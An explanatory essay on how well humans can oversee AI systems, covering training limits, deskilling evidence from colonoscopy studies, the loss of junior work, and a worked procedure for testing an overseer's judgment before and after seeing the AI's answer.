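Exercises and premortems can cover only situations that somebody has imagined. Suppose that an organisation's trainers foresee 70% of the errors its AI system will make. Training raises the share of these errors that a supervisor catches from 40% to 80%, but the supervisor still catches only 40% of the others. At work the supervisor will catch 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of errors, compared with 80% in exercises. Given the pilots' results with the faulty speed indicator, it is realistic to assume that training does little for unforeseen errors.

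Trainers can reduce the gap by using real incidents from other organisations, which don't depend on the trainers' imagination, and by asking people from other fields to write scenarios. But they can't measure how much of the gap remains. Anthropic's testers, for instance, ran many exercises on their models before they encountered one where a supposed simulation was connected to the real internet.

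### How using AI removes practice

Exercises also have to make up for practice that AI takes away. A specialist who used to judge 2,000 cases a year might now judge only the 100 that an AI system refers to a person. That specialist loses 95% of the practice, including the ordinary cases that taught them what normal looks like. If they instead review all 2,000 cases with the AI's answer on the screen, they still see the normal ones. But they rarely have to commit to their own answer, so they seldom find out when they would have been wrong.

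Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. These tasks are closer to what a supervisor of an AI system has to do.

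### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma in the three months before and after AI was introduced.

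| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it. But the rate on days with AI was also lower than before AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. If it was real, either the doctors had lost some skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or something else had reduced detection on all days.

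A heavier workload was an obvious possible explanation. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the doctors may have been hurried or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence, adds that the time of year or the mix of patients could have contributed.

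The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. Rates fell furthest at centres that started with high ones, as we would expect if some of those rates were high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, hardly changed. The study is weak evidence of how large any loss of skill is, though it is still a good reason to look for one.

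van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, argue that some loss of skill can be harmless. If a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. This becomes dangerous if nobody preserves the skills that people need when the tool is absent or misleading. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it.

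In another letter published with theirs, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry about growths that AI is worse at finding. They cite research in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the bowel wall when AI was on, which suggests that the doctors were waiting for it to mark growths. Doctors who do this would tend to miss the same growths as the AI. The Polish study left one such type, sessile serrated lesions, out of its count, and the researchers agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions.

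### What later studies of colonoscopy found

Two later studies found no general decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed 53 doctors at one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms (the number of doctors comes from *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). The doctors' detection rate without AI did not fall, and those who were good at finding adenomas from the start kept improving.

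*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

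Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were plausibly between 24% lower and 12% higher than at the start. Budzyń and colleagues reported a 31% fall in the odds, which is outside that range, though the two studies counted different growths. The less experienced doctors took about two years to complete the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

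Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may drop only while people are still using AI on other patients, and return after they stop. Okumura and colleagues' results count against this, because their hospital used AI in some rooms but not others throughout the three years. A rapid loss of skill among doctors in general therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025. But doctors in all three studies continued to do many colonoscopies without AI, at least for part of the time, so the results may not apply to people who work with AI on every case for many years.

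### Junior work

Trainees have less skill to lose, and AI may help them acquire it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in later independent work than those who had trained without it, but the study had only six participants.

A more serious worry is that juniors will lose the work they learn from. Matt Beane's research on surgical robots, published in 2019, shows how this can happen unintentionally. In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant, so a trainee takes part. With a robot, the surgeon can do most of the operation alone, and many trainees mainly watched. Those who became skilled often learned unofficially, such as by specialising early or operating with little supervision.

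Something similar may be happening in office work. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll data that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see such a fall. AI may not be the only cause, but if firms do hire fewer juniors, the effect on expertise will take years to appear.

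Suppose a firm has 40 senior staff who each stay for 20 years, so it needs two new ones a year. If training takes ten years and the firm halves its intake of juniors today, it will still have 40 seniors in ten years. The number will then fall by one a year until it reaches 20, and hiring more juniors then will not help for another decade. Firms could keep some routine cases for juniors and have them answer before they see the AI's answer. This costs money, and the trained person may leave for a competitor, so firms may do less of it than they collectively need.

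### A test for an overseer

An organisation can use these findings to test someone before relying on that person to oversee an AI system. No study seems to have tested the whole procedure, but there is evidence for most of its steps.

1. **Define the role's tasks.** List every judgment the person has to make, what information they will have and how long they will get. "Provide human oversight" is not a task. "Decide within ten minutes, from the chart and the bedside, whether a newborn with a low risk score needs a doctor" is.
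2. **Count exposure and feedback.** For each task, estimate how many similar cases the person has judged, and in how many of them they learned the outcome.
3. **Hold back unfamiliar scenarios.** Have someone who doesn't train the overseers write these, partly from incidents elsewhere, and use each one only once. Put some into ordinary work unannounced, because people do better when they know a test is coming.
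4. **Record judgments before showing the AI's answer.** Then show it and let the person answer again.
5. **Score misses and false alarms separately.** A miss is an AI error that the person leaves standing, and a false alarm is a correct answer that they overturn.
6. **Compare the person's errors with the AI's.** Count how often the person is right on the scenarios that the AI gets wrong.

The test can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which.

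| Step | Sign of failure | What to do then |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nobody can say what a wrong decision would look like | Rewrite the role, or admit that its purpose is responsibility rather than accuracy |
| Exposure and feedback | The person has met few such cases, or seldom learned how they ended | Find someone whose other work has supplied them, and arrange for outcomes to reach the overseer |
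| Unfamiliar scenarios | The person does well on rehearsed cases and badly on new ones | Vary the practice, then retest with fresh scenarios |
| Judgment before the AI's answer | The person can't decide without the AI, or gives up correct answers after seeing it | Schedule work without AI, and hide its answer until the person has recorded their own |
| Misses and false alarms | Many misses with few false alarms, or many of both | In the first case insert artificial errors to lower the threshold; in the second retrain or replace the person |
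| Comparison with the AI | A good overall score, but few right answers where the AI is wrong | Choose someone with different experience, or give them information the AI lacks |

Suppose a nurse judges 60 held-back scenarios about infection in newborns, and the AI is wrong on half of them. On her own, she is right on 20 of the 30 scenarios the AI gets wrong and 24 of the 30 it gets right. After seeing the AI's answers, she is right on only 12 of the scenarios it gets wrong but 28 of those it gets right. Seeing the answers makes her miss eight more of the AI's errors and wrongly reject four fewer of its correct answers.

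How much authority she should have depends on how often the AI is wrong in actual use. If it is wrong on 40 of every 100 newborns, using her first answers instead would correct about 27 errors and overturn 12 correct answers. If it is wrong on only five, using them would correct about three errors and overturn 19 correct answers. The hospital would then do better to order a blood test or get a second opinion when she disagrees than to replace the AI's answer with hers.

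These estimates are rough. With 30 AI errors in the test, the true share of such cases she would get right by herself could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The hospital would learn more from 30 different kinds of error than from 30 versions of the same one. It would also have to repeat the test with new scenarios whenever it changed the AI system or the patients it treats.
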